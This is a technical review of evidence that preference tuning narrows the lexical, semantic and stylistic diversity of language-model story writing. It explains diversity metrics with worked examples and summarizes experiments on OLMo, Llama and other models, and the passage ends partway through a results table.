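# Loss of creative and semantic diversity in language models after preference tuning: the evidence

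## What is being compared, and how variety in text is measured

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers make chat assistants in two steps. They first train a base model only to predict text. All later training, called post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers people like, and the result is a tuned model. Since 2023, several research groups have reported that a tuned model, given the same request many times, produces a narrower range of answers than its base model. If so, the loss matters most for uses like fiction and brainstorming, where people want varied options. Checking the claim requires a fair comparison of the model before and after post-training, and a way to measure variety.

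### From base model to tuned model

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same next-token training to example answers to instructions.

Preference tuning generally follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, and the developer trains a second model (the reward model) to predict their picks, then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance whether a sum is correct or code passes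 its tests, and training makes right answers more likely.

There is a theoretical reason to expect preference tuning to narrow a model's output. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, note that if training maximizes reward alone, the best strategy is to put all the probability on the single highest-scoring answer. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. In theory this should preserve some of the base model's diversity, but the theory does not establish how much survives in practice.

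### Sampling from a distribution

To produce a story, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this a few hundred times, so the same prompt gives a different story on each run. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible stories. Nobody can list them all, so researchers sample from the distribution. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 stories per writing prompt, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses 16 answers per prompt.

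Given K answers to each of N prompts, the usual procedure is to score the variety within each set of K and then average over prompts:

```
average diversity = (1/N) × [ Div(set 1) + Div(set 2) + … + Div(set N) ]
```

This is per-prompt diversity. Across-prompt diversity is the variety among pooled answers to different prompts. A model that had exactly one story for each of fifty prompts would have no per-prompt diversity, but if those fifty stories were very different from one another, its across-prompt diversity could still be high. The per-prompt figure is the relevant one for someone who asks for ten ideas and wants ten different ones. Across-prompt figures bear more on whether everyone's stories are starting to sound alike.

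Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish diversity of form (how a text says something) from diversity of content (what it says). Their example is a set of replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes: "Not much", "It was pretty dull", "Very little, it was uneventful". The replies all give the same message in different words. Later work mostly uses the terms lexical diversity for variety in words and word sequences, and semantic diversity for variety in meaning. It is easy to change a text's words while keeping its meaning, but almost impossible to change its meaning while keeping its words.

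Diversity is how much a model's outputs differ from each other, whereas novelty is how far they are from what already exists. A model that recited fifty published stories from memory would be very diverse but not novel, and one that wrote a single unprecedented story fifty times would be novel but not diverse. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a study of creative generation, therefore scores the two separately. Diversity is also distinct from quality, since texts made of random tokens differ from each other about as much as texts can but are meaningless.

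### The measures

The standard semantic measure starts from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed by a separate model in such a way that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Mean pairwise cosine distance subtracts that from 1 and averages over every pair in the set:

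```
D = [ 2 / (K(K − 1)) ] × Σ ( 1 − cos(e_i, e_j) ),   summed over all pairs i < j
```

Tevet and Berant pointed out that the same method turns any similarity score for two sentences into a diversity score for a set of sentences.

Distances reported in different papers are not always directly comparable. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) rescales the cosine to run from 0 to 1 before subtracting, which halves every distance relative to the formula above.

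Average distance also levels off as the number of distinct texts grows. Suppose ten stories are five stories, each written twice, and different stories have nothing in common. Of the 45 pairs, 40 are at distance 1 and 5 at distance 0, so D is 0.89. Ten wholly different stories would score 1, so doubling the number of distinct stories raises D by only about an eighth.

For wording, the common score is distinct-n: the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in the set, divided by the total number of n-grams. The ratio falls as texts get longer, because writers reuse words. Psycholinguists met this decades ago, when they applied the same ratio to the speech of children with communication disorders and found that it dropped the more a child talked. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD),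 which divides instead by the number of different tokens that C random draws from the vocabulary would produce on average:

```
EAD = N / ( V × [ 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C ] )
```

Here N is the number of distinct tokens in the set, C is the total number of tokens, and V is the vocabulary size. The term in square brackets is the probability that a given vocabulary item appears at least once.

The correction is large only when C is comparable to V. With the vocabulary of 30,522 tokens that Liu and colleagues used, ten stories of 500 tokens make C equal to 5,000 and the denominator about 4,612, which is 8% below the plain count. For longer n-grams the correction practically disappears. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) extends EAD to n-grams by raising the vocabulary size to the power n. For pairs of tokens, that makes V about 930 million, and EAD then agrees with plain distinct-2 to several decimal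 places. So EAD should remain sensitive to length on small sets of stories, and a difference in EAD between two models that write at different lengths may partly reflect length.

### The Vendi Score, worked by hand

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed from ecology, where biologists express the diversity of a population as an effective number of species. Their score gives the effective number of different items in a set: 1 if all K are identical, K if all are wholly dissimilar. The calculation has three steps. Fill a K-by-K table S with the similarity of every item to every other, with 1s down the diagonal. Divide it by K and find its eigenvalues λ, which for a table of this kind are never negative and always add up to 1. Then take the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

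```
VS = exp( − Σ λ_i ln λ_i ),   with 0 ln 0 counted as 0
```

Take four stories that form two pairs of duplicates, the pairs having nothing in common:

```
          1  1  0  0
S/4 = ¼ × 1  1  0  0
          0  0  1  1
          0  0  1  1
```

Each pair contributes one eigenvalue of ½ and one of 0. The entropy is −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2, and the exponential of ln 2 is 2, so the four files, which contain two distinct stories, score 2. In a simple case like this, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of the set that each distinct story takes up. With three copies of one story and one of another, they would be ¾ and ¼, and the score would drop to 1.75.

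Real stories are seldom either identical or unrelated. For two stories with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2.

```
s = 0.8:   λ = 0.9 and 0.1   entropy = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325   VS = 1.38
s = 0.2:   λ = 0.6 and 0.4   entropy = 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673   VS = 1.96
```

Two stories with a similarity of 0.2 already have a Vendi Score of almost 2, so changes in similarity affect the score little when stories are dissimilar and a lot when they are similar. In the earlier example, five stories each written twice score 5 and ten different stories score 10, while the average distance is nearly the same for both sets.

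The score also grows with the size of the set. Two stories with similarity 0.5 score 1.75, while sixteen stories with the same pairwise similarity score 7.1. Scores are therefore comparable only between sets with equal numbers of samples.

A Vendi Score depends on which features of the texts are compared. Peeperkorn and colleagues compute one set of scores from n-gram counts, which measures lexical diversity, and another from embeddings, which measures semantic diversity. The choice of embedding can also change the result. *emb-diversity* (2026), which presents a software tool for such measurements, compares essays by people and by language models on the same topics. With a general-purpose semantic embedding, the mean pairwise distances are nearly identical, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With an embedding trained to represent writing style, they are 0.348 for people and 0.089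 for models.

### Checks against human judgment

Tevet and Berant ran the first systematic test of whether such scores track what people would recognise as variety. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt, as different in content as possible, and then to pick one response and rephrase it five times. The first set had high content diversity and the second had low, but the wording varied widely in both. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the kind of set (0 means no relation, and higher is better). The human raters were other crowd workers, who rated each set's diversity on a five-point scale.

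| Score | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Completions of three-word openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human raters | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Embeddings are clearly better than n-grams at measuring variety, and somewhat worse than people. The gap between embeddings and people is small for replies, mostly because people did not judge the variety of replies very well either.

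The evidence for EAD is thinner. Liu and colleagues found that the rank correlation with human diversity ratings rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another, but each correlation is based on only ten dialogue systems.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested twelve diversity measures on sets of short sentences about everyday situations. They compared the measures with diversity ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which agreed with human annotators on 80.6% of a sample of 70 pairs of sets. On the main dataset, a Vendi Score computed from embeddings agreed with GPT-4o on which set was more diverse in 73 to 81% of pairs, depending on which model had written the sentences. Self-BLEU, a score of n-gram overlap, agreed in 48 to 53%, which is about chance. The n-gram overlap scores performed reasonably well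 on well-formed sentences but much worse on bad ones, with agreement as low as 28%. On a second dataset, of explanations for why a statement makes no sense, the embedding and n-gram measures performed about equally well. Using one language model to validate scores from another is somewhat circular, and the human check does not fully remove this problem, because the five annotators agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

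For short stories, the best check is recent and small. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos had people rate sets of five stories from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each trained with a different method for increasing diversity. One version had the highest cosine distance, at 0.236 against 0.226 for the runner-up, but raters scored it much lower for diversity, at 2.95 out of 5 against 3.87. It was also the version with incoherent stories, fewer than 2% of which met the study's standard for a complete narrative. Either the raters marked down variety because the writing was bad, or the incoherence inflated the cosine distance. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos raise both possibilities, and the experiment can't separate them. Tevet and Berant had already seen the first problem in pilot tests, where people gave low diversity ratings to varied but poor sets, and they changed their questionnaire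 to counter it.

*One Model, Many Modes* compared diversity scores from n-grams, embeddings and a language-model judge. The scores mostly ranked generation methods in the same order, but agreed less about individual outputs. As a working rule, a difference in diversity between two models is probably real if it is large and averaged over many prompts, but may well not be if it is small or appears on only one kind of measure.

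### Problems that every comparison faces

A base model and a tuned model may respond to the same instruction with different kinds of text. Given "Write a story about a lighthouse", a tuned model writes a story, but a base model may produce a list of other writing exercises. Peeperkorn and colleagues therefore give both models the writing prompt, the words "The story is as follows:", and the first 20 tokens of a story by a human author to continue. This makes the outputs comparable, but the fifty different human openings themselves add some variety to both sets, so the measured gap may be smaller than the one users would see. They also run the tuned model with and without its chat template (the fixed markers that prompt it to answer as an assistant), because the format of a prompt can itself change diversity.

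Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's word probabilities before it draws each word. If a model gives one word a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a temperature of 0.6 changes them to 0.91 and 0.09. Karouzos and colleagues sample every model at 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. Using the same temperature for every model is the cleaner experiment, but it makes the base model less varied than it would be in ordinary use. Using each model's recommended temperature would better reflect how people use the models, but it would mix the effect of training with the effect of temperature.

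Sampling temperature affects some measures of diversity more than others. When Tevet and Berant varied it from 0.2 to 1.2, the distinct n-grams measure correlated strongly with temperature (0.76 to 0.91), while human raters noticed the changes less. They concluded that temperature mostly changes form. A lexical difference between two models could therefore come partly from their settings, and raising the temperature may not produce more varied ideas.

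Base and tuned models often produce texts of different lengths, which distorts n-gram scores as described above. Peeperkorn and colleagues capped every story at 500 tokens. Karouzos and colleagues found that output length did not explain their ordering of models.

Incoherence is the most serious of these problems because a base model that wanders off topic or breaks down halfway will score as more diverse on any measure that ignores quality. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled all the words in sets of sensible sentences, distinct-4 rose from 93.0 to 99.9 out of 100. Sentences that a model had written to be deliberately nonsensical also scored higher than sensible ones on one embedding-based Vendi Score, at 2.63 against 2.01. Shypula and colleagues found the same problem on open-ended programming tasks, where the base version of Llama 3.1 looked the most diverse of three by cosine distance,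 although very few of its programs ran properly. One remedy is to count outputs only to the extent that they are good, which Shypula and colleagues call effective semantic diversity.

Embeddings may also capture plot poorly. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which systems decided which of two plot summaries was closer to a third in its course of events, outcome and theme, regardless of names and settings. Guessing would score 50%. A common embedding model scored 58.5%, the best embedding system 72%, and the organisers estimate that a single human annotator would score about 78%. They kept only triples on which two commercial language models disagreed, so these figures understate how well embeddings do on ordinary stories. The best embedding system first reduced each summary to its course of action and embedded only that, so surface detail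 presumably obscures the plot when the whole summary is embedded.

If a tuned model writes the same plot ten times with new names and a new town, the embeddings may be far enough apart that the score understates the narrowing. Shypula and colleagues raise the more general concern that common embedding models were trained mostly on human writing, and that nobody has established how well they work on the output of language models.

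### Which comparisons can show an effect of tuning

To attribute a loss of variety to post-training, researchers have to compare a base model with tuned models made from it. Comparing checkpoints, copies of the model saved after each stage, is better still because it shows which stage changes the variety. Karouzos and colleagues use Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released checkpoints along several training routes from one base model.

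Models tuned from the same base can still differ in more than the tuning method. Shypula and colleagues group models by base and by method, but their SFT and DPO versions of Llama 2 come from the Tulu project, while the RLHF version is Meta's own chat model. The two developers used different data as well as different methods, so a gap between Tulu's versions and Meta's could come from either. Comparing two companies' chatbots gives even weaker evidence, because the base model differs too.

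Comparing a tuned model with human writers cannot show an effect of tuning. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos report an average cosine distance of 0.297 among human stories written to the same prompt, and 0.125 among stories from the standard tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. This large gap matters to anyone considering replacing a group of writers with one model. But the human stories come from many people with different lives and reading habits, while the model's stories come from one system, so the untuned base model might also have scored below the humans. Without its score, we can't tell how much of the gap post-training caused.

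## Writing-prompt stories from five open model families

Peeperkorn and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of five open models on one task, writing a short story from a prompt. The models were Google's Gemma 2 9B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. The two OLMo models share a developer, so the five are not fully independent cases.

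The prompts come from a Reddit forum where users post a premise and other users reply with stories. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) turned three years of these exchanges into a dataset called WritingPrompts. Peeperkorn and colleagues took 53 prompts with 50 human stories each. For each prompt, they generated 50 stories of up to 500 tokens with every model version they tested, giving 2,650 stories per version.

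### Borrowed openings

Every generation began with the first 20 tokens of one of the human stories, so that base and tuned models would both write stories. The 50 openings themselves add variety, since each may already fix the narrator, the tense and a character's name. A tuned model that always continued a given opening the same way would still produce 50 different stories, so this design can't detect a complete collapse.

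The openings may also take the tuned model past the point where its range of choices narrows most, because they replace some of its early choices with a human author's. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) measured tuned models' uncertainty about each next token over the first 50 tokens of their replies to 128 instructions. The models were less uncertain with the chat template, and the effect appeared early in the reply.

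### Results by measure

Peeperkorn and colleagues computed three scores on the 50 stories for each prompt and averaged them over prompts. Two are Vendi Scores, one on n-grams and one on embeddings. The third, truncated entropy, estimates how widely the embeddings spread, using only the directions in which they vary most. The other three measures pool the stories from all 53 prompts and compare them with the human stories.

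| Measure | Stories compared | Tuned model relative to base |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score, embeddings | Within each prompt | Lower, p < 0.001 |
| Vendi Score, n-grams | Within each prompt | Lower, p < 0.001 |
| Truncated entropy, embeddings | Within each prompt | Lower, p < 0.001 |
| Recall | Pooled, against human stories | Lower |
| Precision | Pooled, against human stories | Higher |
| MAUVE | Pooled, against human stories | Lower |

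The significance levels hold for all five models. They come from paired tests, which check whether the drop is consistent across prompts. With 53 prompts, a one-tailed test reaches p < 0.001 once the average drop is about 0.45 of the standard deviation of the drops, so a fairly modest loss could be significant. The result is convincing because lexical and semantic scores fell together in every model, which a change in wording alone would be unlikely to cause.

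### What precision and recall measure

*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) introduced this version of the two measures for images. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to text. The procedure turns every human and model text into an embedding, then draws a ball around each human text just large enough to reach its k-th nearest human neighbour (Le Bronnec and colleagues use k = 4). Together, these balls form the human region. The model region is formed the same way from the model's texts.

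```
precision = share of model texts that lie inside the human region
recall    = share of human texts that lie inside the model region
```

A toy case shows how precision and recall can move in opposite directions. Suppose stories are points on a line, k is 1, and six human stories lie at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Each is at distance 1 from its nearest neighbour, so the human region runs from 0 to 7. A tuned model writes six nearly identical stories at 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4 and 3.5. All six lie in the human region, so precision is 1. The model region runs only from 2.9 to 3.6 and contains one human story, so recall is 1/6.

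Peeperkorn and colleagues found this pattern in a much milder form. After tuning, a larger share of a model's stories resembled something a person had written for the forum, but a smaller share of the human stories resembled anything the model wrote. The first share, precision, serves as the measure of quality here, but only in a narrow sense, because a brilliant story unlike anything on Reddit would lower it.

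Both measures pool all the prompts, so the fall in recall could come from repetition among stories for the same prompt or from stories for different prompts becoming more alike. The per-prompt scores show that the first happened, but they don't rule out the second.

Le Bronnec and colleagues had already found that tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models had higher precision and lower recall when continuing web articles. In a separate task, writing Wikipedia-style biographies, recall correlated with diversity ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The recall scores levelled off at about 3,000 samples, and with 4,000 samples they varied by only about 0.01 between repeated runs. Peeperkorn and colleagues used 2,650 stories per condition, slightly fewer than 3,000, but this matters little because every condition has the same number.

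Outliers are a bigger worry because one bad story can inflate recall. If the toy model's last story moved from 3.5 to 13, as if one output had turned into nonsense, its nearest neighbour would be 9.6 away. Its ball would then stretch from 3.4 to 22.6 and include the human stories at 4, 5 and 6, raising recall from 1/6 to 4/6. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) criticised the measures for this sensitivity in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, and also showed that they can fail to identify two identical distributions as a match. *Position* (2025) applied simple sanity checks to the available quality and diversity metrics for generative models and found that every metric failed many of them. In the story experiment, base models had lower precision, meaning that more of their output lay outside the human region, so some of their advantage in recall may come from stray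 texts of this kind.

MAUVE is harder to interpret because it gives one number for how closely two distributions match, and both poor quality and low variety lower it. Le Bronnec and colleagues illustrated this with a reference set of articles on world news and sport. A set with only world news and a set that added business and science received almost the same MAUVE score, although the first lacked variety and the second included off-topic articles. On the web articles, MAUVE did not clearly separate base from tuned models.

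In the story experiment, MAUVE fell after tuning. Peeperkorn and colleagues attribute the fall to many similar outputs, which is reasonable because precision rose at the same time. But this inference depends on the other measures, so MAUVE adds little independent evidence.

### Separating the weights from the chat template

A tuned model differs from its base in its weights, and people usually also prompt it differently, through a chat template. Peeperkorn and colleagues separated the two by testing three conditions:

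- the base model with a plain completion prompt
- the tuned model with the same completion prompt
- the tuned model with its chat template.

Diversity fell significantly between the first condition and the second, which differ only in the model's weights. Between the second and the third, which differ only in format, it fell again (p < 0.01), except on the n-gram Vendi Score for Llama 3.1 8B. So the template accounts for part of the loss, but a tuned model is less varied than its base even without it. People using a chat product get both losses. The template also lowered the quality scores, but these are higher for text that resembles Reddit stories, and an assistant's usual style may not.

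Yun and colleagues independently tested the template's effect. They gave five tuned models 512 prompts from the same Reddit dataset, sampled ten responses to each, and measured the mean pairwise cosine distance between embeddings. Each model had the same weights in both columns.

| Tuned model | With chat template | Instruction alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.328 | 0.420 |
| Tulu 3 8B (SFT only) | 0.524 | 0.616 |
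| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.313 | 0.429 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.370 | 0.482 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.355 | 0.456 |

Removing the template raised the distance by 18% to 37%. In another test, on a small Llama model, asking for creativity inside the template raised the distance only from 0.329 to 0.343, while removing the template raised it to 0.477.

These gains probably overstate the template's effect on stories. Yun and colleagues supplied no human opening, so without the template some of the responses may not have been stories. When they used a reward model to pick the best of several answers to general questions, the templated answers also won more often. Peeperkorn and colleagues' design handles this better because the human opening keeps all three conditions on the same task.

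### Differences between models and training stages

Llama 3.1 8B lost the least diversity of the five. Peeperkorn and colleagues suggest that it may be a better model to begin with, and point to earlier work in which a Llama model improved after training on fewer but better and more varied examples. They did not test this explanation. The five models differ in base training, tuning data and tuning method, so comparing them can't establish why Llama lost less.

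For the two OLMo models, Peeperkorn and colleagues also tested intermediate checkpoints. SFT and DPO both reduced diversity, with DPO causing a much larger drop in recall and MAUVE than SFT. The RLVR stage, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes for OLMo 2, had little further effect. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that RLVR used mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints. The model therefore got no direct training on stories at this stage, which may explain the small effect.

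### Mixing the base model back in

Peeperkorn and colleagues then tried to recover some of the lost variety without retraining. Their method, conformative decoding, runs the tuned model and its base side by side and averages their log-probabilities for each next token. In the experiment the two models had equal weight:

```
log p_mixed = ½ log p_base + ½ log p_tuned   (then rescaled so that probabilities sum to 1)
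```

If the tuned model gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the base model gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the mixture gives 0.62 and 0.38. The method considers only the most probable tokens that together make up at least 95% of the tuned model's probability. The base model can therefore change the relative probabilities of these tokens, but it can't introduce a token to which the tuned model gives almost no probability.

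For four of the five models, all three per-prompt scores rose (p < 0.001), while precision held steady or improved slightly. Llama 3.1 8B was again the exception. Its n-gram Vendi Score fell significantly, though its pooled scores improved. The gains were modest, as expected, because the method still relies on the tuned model for its shortlist. But they suggest that some alternatives remained on that shortlist after tuning, with too little probability to appear often.

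### Limits of the experiment

All five models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Le Bronnec and colleagues found that larger models had higher recall, so size may partly offset the loss. But their tuned models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, still had lower recall than the corresponding base models.

No human judges took part. Peeperkorn and colleagues explain that comparing sets of long narratives would require so much reading that it would tire participants, and that shortening the stories would change how varied they seemed. The experiment therefore shows a narrower spread of word sequences and embeddings, but it did not test whether readers would notice the same narrowing in plot or character.

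They also compared base and tuned models at only one sampling setting. Yun and colleagues found that raising the temperature increased diversity in tuned models, but by much less when the chat template was present. The differences between the three conditions may well depend on temperature, and measuring how would require testing more than one setting.

The last problem, which Peeperkorn and colleagues acknowledge, is that the models may have seen the human stories during base training. *Dolma* (2024) describes the OLMo project's training corpus, which drew on 378 million Reddit posts from 2005 to early 2023. Its filters removed opening posts shorter than 400 characters and comments shorter than 500. Most writing prompts are a sentence or two long, so the filters would have removed many of them but could have kept the stories posted as comments.

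*Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) checked 1,000 stories from the dataset for signs of such exposure. Its detector flagged 2.5% of them for Mistral 7B, but it barely beat chance on that model, scoring 51.2% against a chance level of 50% when tested on identifying which books were in a common training set. On a 70-billion-parameter relative of Llama 2, the detector scored 92.1% on the same test and flagged only 0.8% of the stories. That is some evidence against exposure for one model family, though the model isn't one of the five in the experiment.

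Both versions of a model share the same base training, so seeing the human stories in training would not automatically favour either, but it could still bias the comparison if the base model recites more readily. Given the openings of 50 stories it had memorised, a base model might reproduce parts of them and so score very well on recall, MAUVE and per-prompt diversity without inventing anything. Part of the measured gap would then come from the tuned model reciting less. Repeating the experiment with stories written after the models' training data ended would separate this effect from a loss of diversity in what the models invent.

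## Continuing published short stories at four stages of training

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, also had models continue human stories, but they supplied at least 40% of each story, whereas Peeperkorn and colleagues supplied 20 tokens. They followed one larger model through four checkpoints and measured variation within each story as well as between stories. Only variation between stories is directly relevant to whether repeated requests give different results, since a model could write the same turbulent story every time or write placid stories that have nothing in common.

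### The experiment

The model is the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, saved as a base model and again after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) write in *Olmo 3* that this training route aims for short, direct answers without visible reasoning. They added SFT examples of calling outside software and adjusted the DPO data to favour concise answers. They do not list fiction among the target abilities.

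| Source | Stories | How the stories came about |
|---|---|---|
| The New Yorker | 3,023 | Professional fiction from 1945 to 2019, selected and edited by the magazine |
| Tell Me A Story | 230 | 28 recruited writers answered prompts in workshops, with feedback and revision |
| StoryStar | 100 | Writers published them on an open website without editorial review |

Li and colleagues cut each story after 40, 60, 80 and 90% of its sentences. They sampled five continuations from each cut at a fairly high temperature of 1.2, for a total of about 67,000 per checkpoint. They used the rest of the original story as the human comparison.

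The base model received only the story so far. The tuned models received it inside a chat template, with an instruction to finish the story at roughly the original length and in the same tone, style and voice. The step from base to SFT therefore changes both the prompt and the weights, while later steps change only the weights.

### Topic jumps within a story

For the first measurement, Li and colleagues computed an embedding for every sentence and took the distance from each sentence to the next. They then calculated the coefficient of variation (CV) of these jumps:

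```
CV = standard deviation of the jumps / mean jump
```

Four jumps of 1.1 have a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0. Jumps of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4 have the same mean but a CV of 0.18. A story scores high if it stays on one subject for several sentences and then moves abruptly to another.

In one human story from the study, a snorkeller drifts on gentle waves and wishes the moment would last, until the boat's bell clangs for lunch. The story has a CV of 0.42. From the same opening, the RLVR checkpoint wrote a single scene of rising suspense about a shadow on the sand, with a CV of 0.11. Li and colleagues chose this pair because the gap is large, and the average difference is much smaller.

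For The New Yorker, the human average was about 0.105. The base model was 8.0% below that, the SFT checkpoint 15.1% below, and the DPO and RLVR checkpoints both 22.2% below. The average jump did not get smaller (1.167 at RLVR and 1.133 in human text), so the tuned model moves between topics as much as the human authors do, but at a steadier pace. Li and colleagues also shuffled the sentences within each continuation to see how much of the unevenness came from sentence order. Human text scored 0.023 higher than its shuffled version, while RLVR text scored only 0.005 higher than its own.

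The decline is not always gradual for individual sources and cuts. On Tell Me A Story, the base model matched the human CV of 0.098, and the whole drop came at SFT. With New Yorker stories cut at 90%, the base model was slightly more even than any tuned checkpoint, at 0.075 against 0.078. For every source and every cut, however, the final model's topic jumps were more even than those of the human authors.

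### Emotional and neutral sentences

The second measurement uses a classifier that labels each sentence with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. Li and colleagues grouped anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust as "conflict", and surprise, curiosity, confusion and realization as "surprise and curiosity". The table gives the percentage of sentences in each group for New Yorker continuations.

| Writer | Conflict | Surprise and curiosity | Neutral |
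|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 20.0 | 21.0 | 28.7 |
| Base | 46.7 | 32.5 | 13.2 |
| SFT | 10.6 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| DPO | 8.4 | 13.6 | 43.1 |
| RLVR | 7.7 | 13.0 | 45.1 |

In one example, a painter wakes after an uncanny night. The base model's continuation includes the line "Something was terribly wrong", while in the RLVR checkpoint's continuation the painter feels "strangely refreshed". Over the whole continuation, 68% of the RLVR checkpoint's sentences were neutral, compared with 32% of the human author's.

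The tuned model lost mainly angry and puzzled sentences, which Li and colleagues tracked because theories of narrative link conflict, surprise and curiosity to tension. Fearful and nervous sentences, by contrast, rose from 8.0% in human text to 10.3% at RLVR, and sad ones from 8.6% to 10.9%.

The classifier labeled only 66% of test sentences correctly. Li and colleagues argue that it makes the same errors on human and model text, so the errors would shrink the measured gap rather than create one. This assumption is reasonable for the DPO and RLVR checkpoints, whose sentences are about as long as the human authors'. It is less safe for the base model, for reasons that also affect the style results.

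### Style across different stories

The third measurement compares whole continuations. Li and colleagues used an embedding trained to capture style regardless of content, averaged it over the sentences of each continuation, and measured how widely these averages varied. For stories from The New Yorker, the base model's variance was 6.03 times the human level. It fell to 0.84 times after SFT, 0.49 after DPO and 0.52 after RLVR. Variance is in squared units, so the typical distance from the average style fell from about 2.5 times the human level in the base model to about 0.7 times after DPO and RLVR.

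*Narrative Flattening* compares one model with many authors, who would differ in style anyway. *StoryScope* (2026) has the same problem. It compared stories by features such as plot, characters and order of events, and found that AI stories cluster more tightly than human stories.

The differences between the three sources also shrank. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up 41.0% of human sentences in The New Yorker, 26.5% in Tell Me A Story and 23.2% in StoryStar. At RLVR the shares were 20.7%, 19.5% and 17.3%. The final checkpoint's style was nearly the same for all three sources, although it was prompted to keep the style of the story it was continuing. The base model had exaggerated the differences between sources on emotion, with 79.2%, 44.9% and 33.4%.

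### Five continuations of one opening

Li and colleagues measured how much a model's five continuations of the same opening differed in style, with the base model's score set to 1. This is the comparison closest to asking a model the same thing repeatedly. It involves no human writers, so the number of authors can't affect it.

| Checkpoint | Variance among the five | Mean distance between pairs |
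|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SFT | 0.83 | 1.14 |
| DPO | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| RLVR | 0.43 | 0.76 |

The two columns give conflicting results for SFT. A few base-model continuations that were far from the rest could explain this, because variance depends on squared distances. For example, three pairs at distances 1, 3 and 3 have a lower mean distance than three pairs all at 2.45, but a higher mean squared distance. It is therefore unclear whether SFT made the five continuations less diverse.

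DPO clearly reduced diversity. Variance fell by more than half between SFT and DPO, and mean distance fell by about a third, with the same prompt and temperature and similar lengths. RLVR then changed little. Peeperkorn and colleagues found the same order of effects in two smaller, older OLMo models, using different measures.

This result concerns only style. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the five continuations shared a plot, and stories in the same voice could still end differently.

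### Was the base model more varied than people?

On the New Yorker averages, post-training seems to remove an excess of conflict and stylistic variance, then push both below human levels. The base model had more than twice the human share of conflict and six times the human variance in style, while the final model had less than half the human share and about half the human variance. But several details suggest that much of the base model's excess came from this particular setup.

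Sentence length affects this comparison. The base model's continuations of New Yorker stories averaged 498 words in 12 sentences, or about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human authors and 15 for the RLVR checkpoint. A longer sentence has more room for an angry phrase that determines its label. An average over 12 sentences is also noisier than one over 56, which inflates the variance between continuations. When Li and colleagues used eight sentences from every continuation, the base model's style variance fell from 6.03 to 2.50 times the human level, and that of the tuned checkpoints fell to between 0.27 and 0.44 times.

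The prompt mattered even more. In a control experiment, Li and colleagues gave the base model the same kind of instruction as the tuned models, written as plain text before the story. The table shows style variance relative to human text, with all values recalculated on a matched set of stories, so they differ somewhat from those above.

| Source | Base | Base with instruction | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
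|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New Yorker | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Tell Me A Story | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| StoryStar | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

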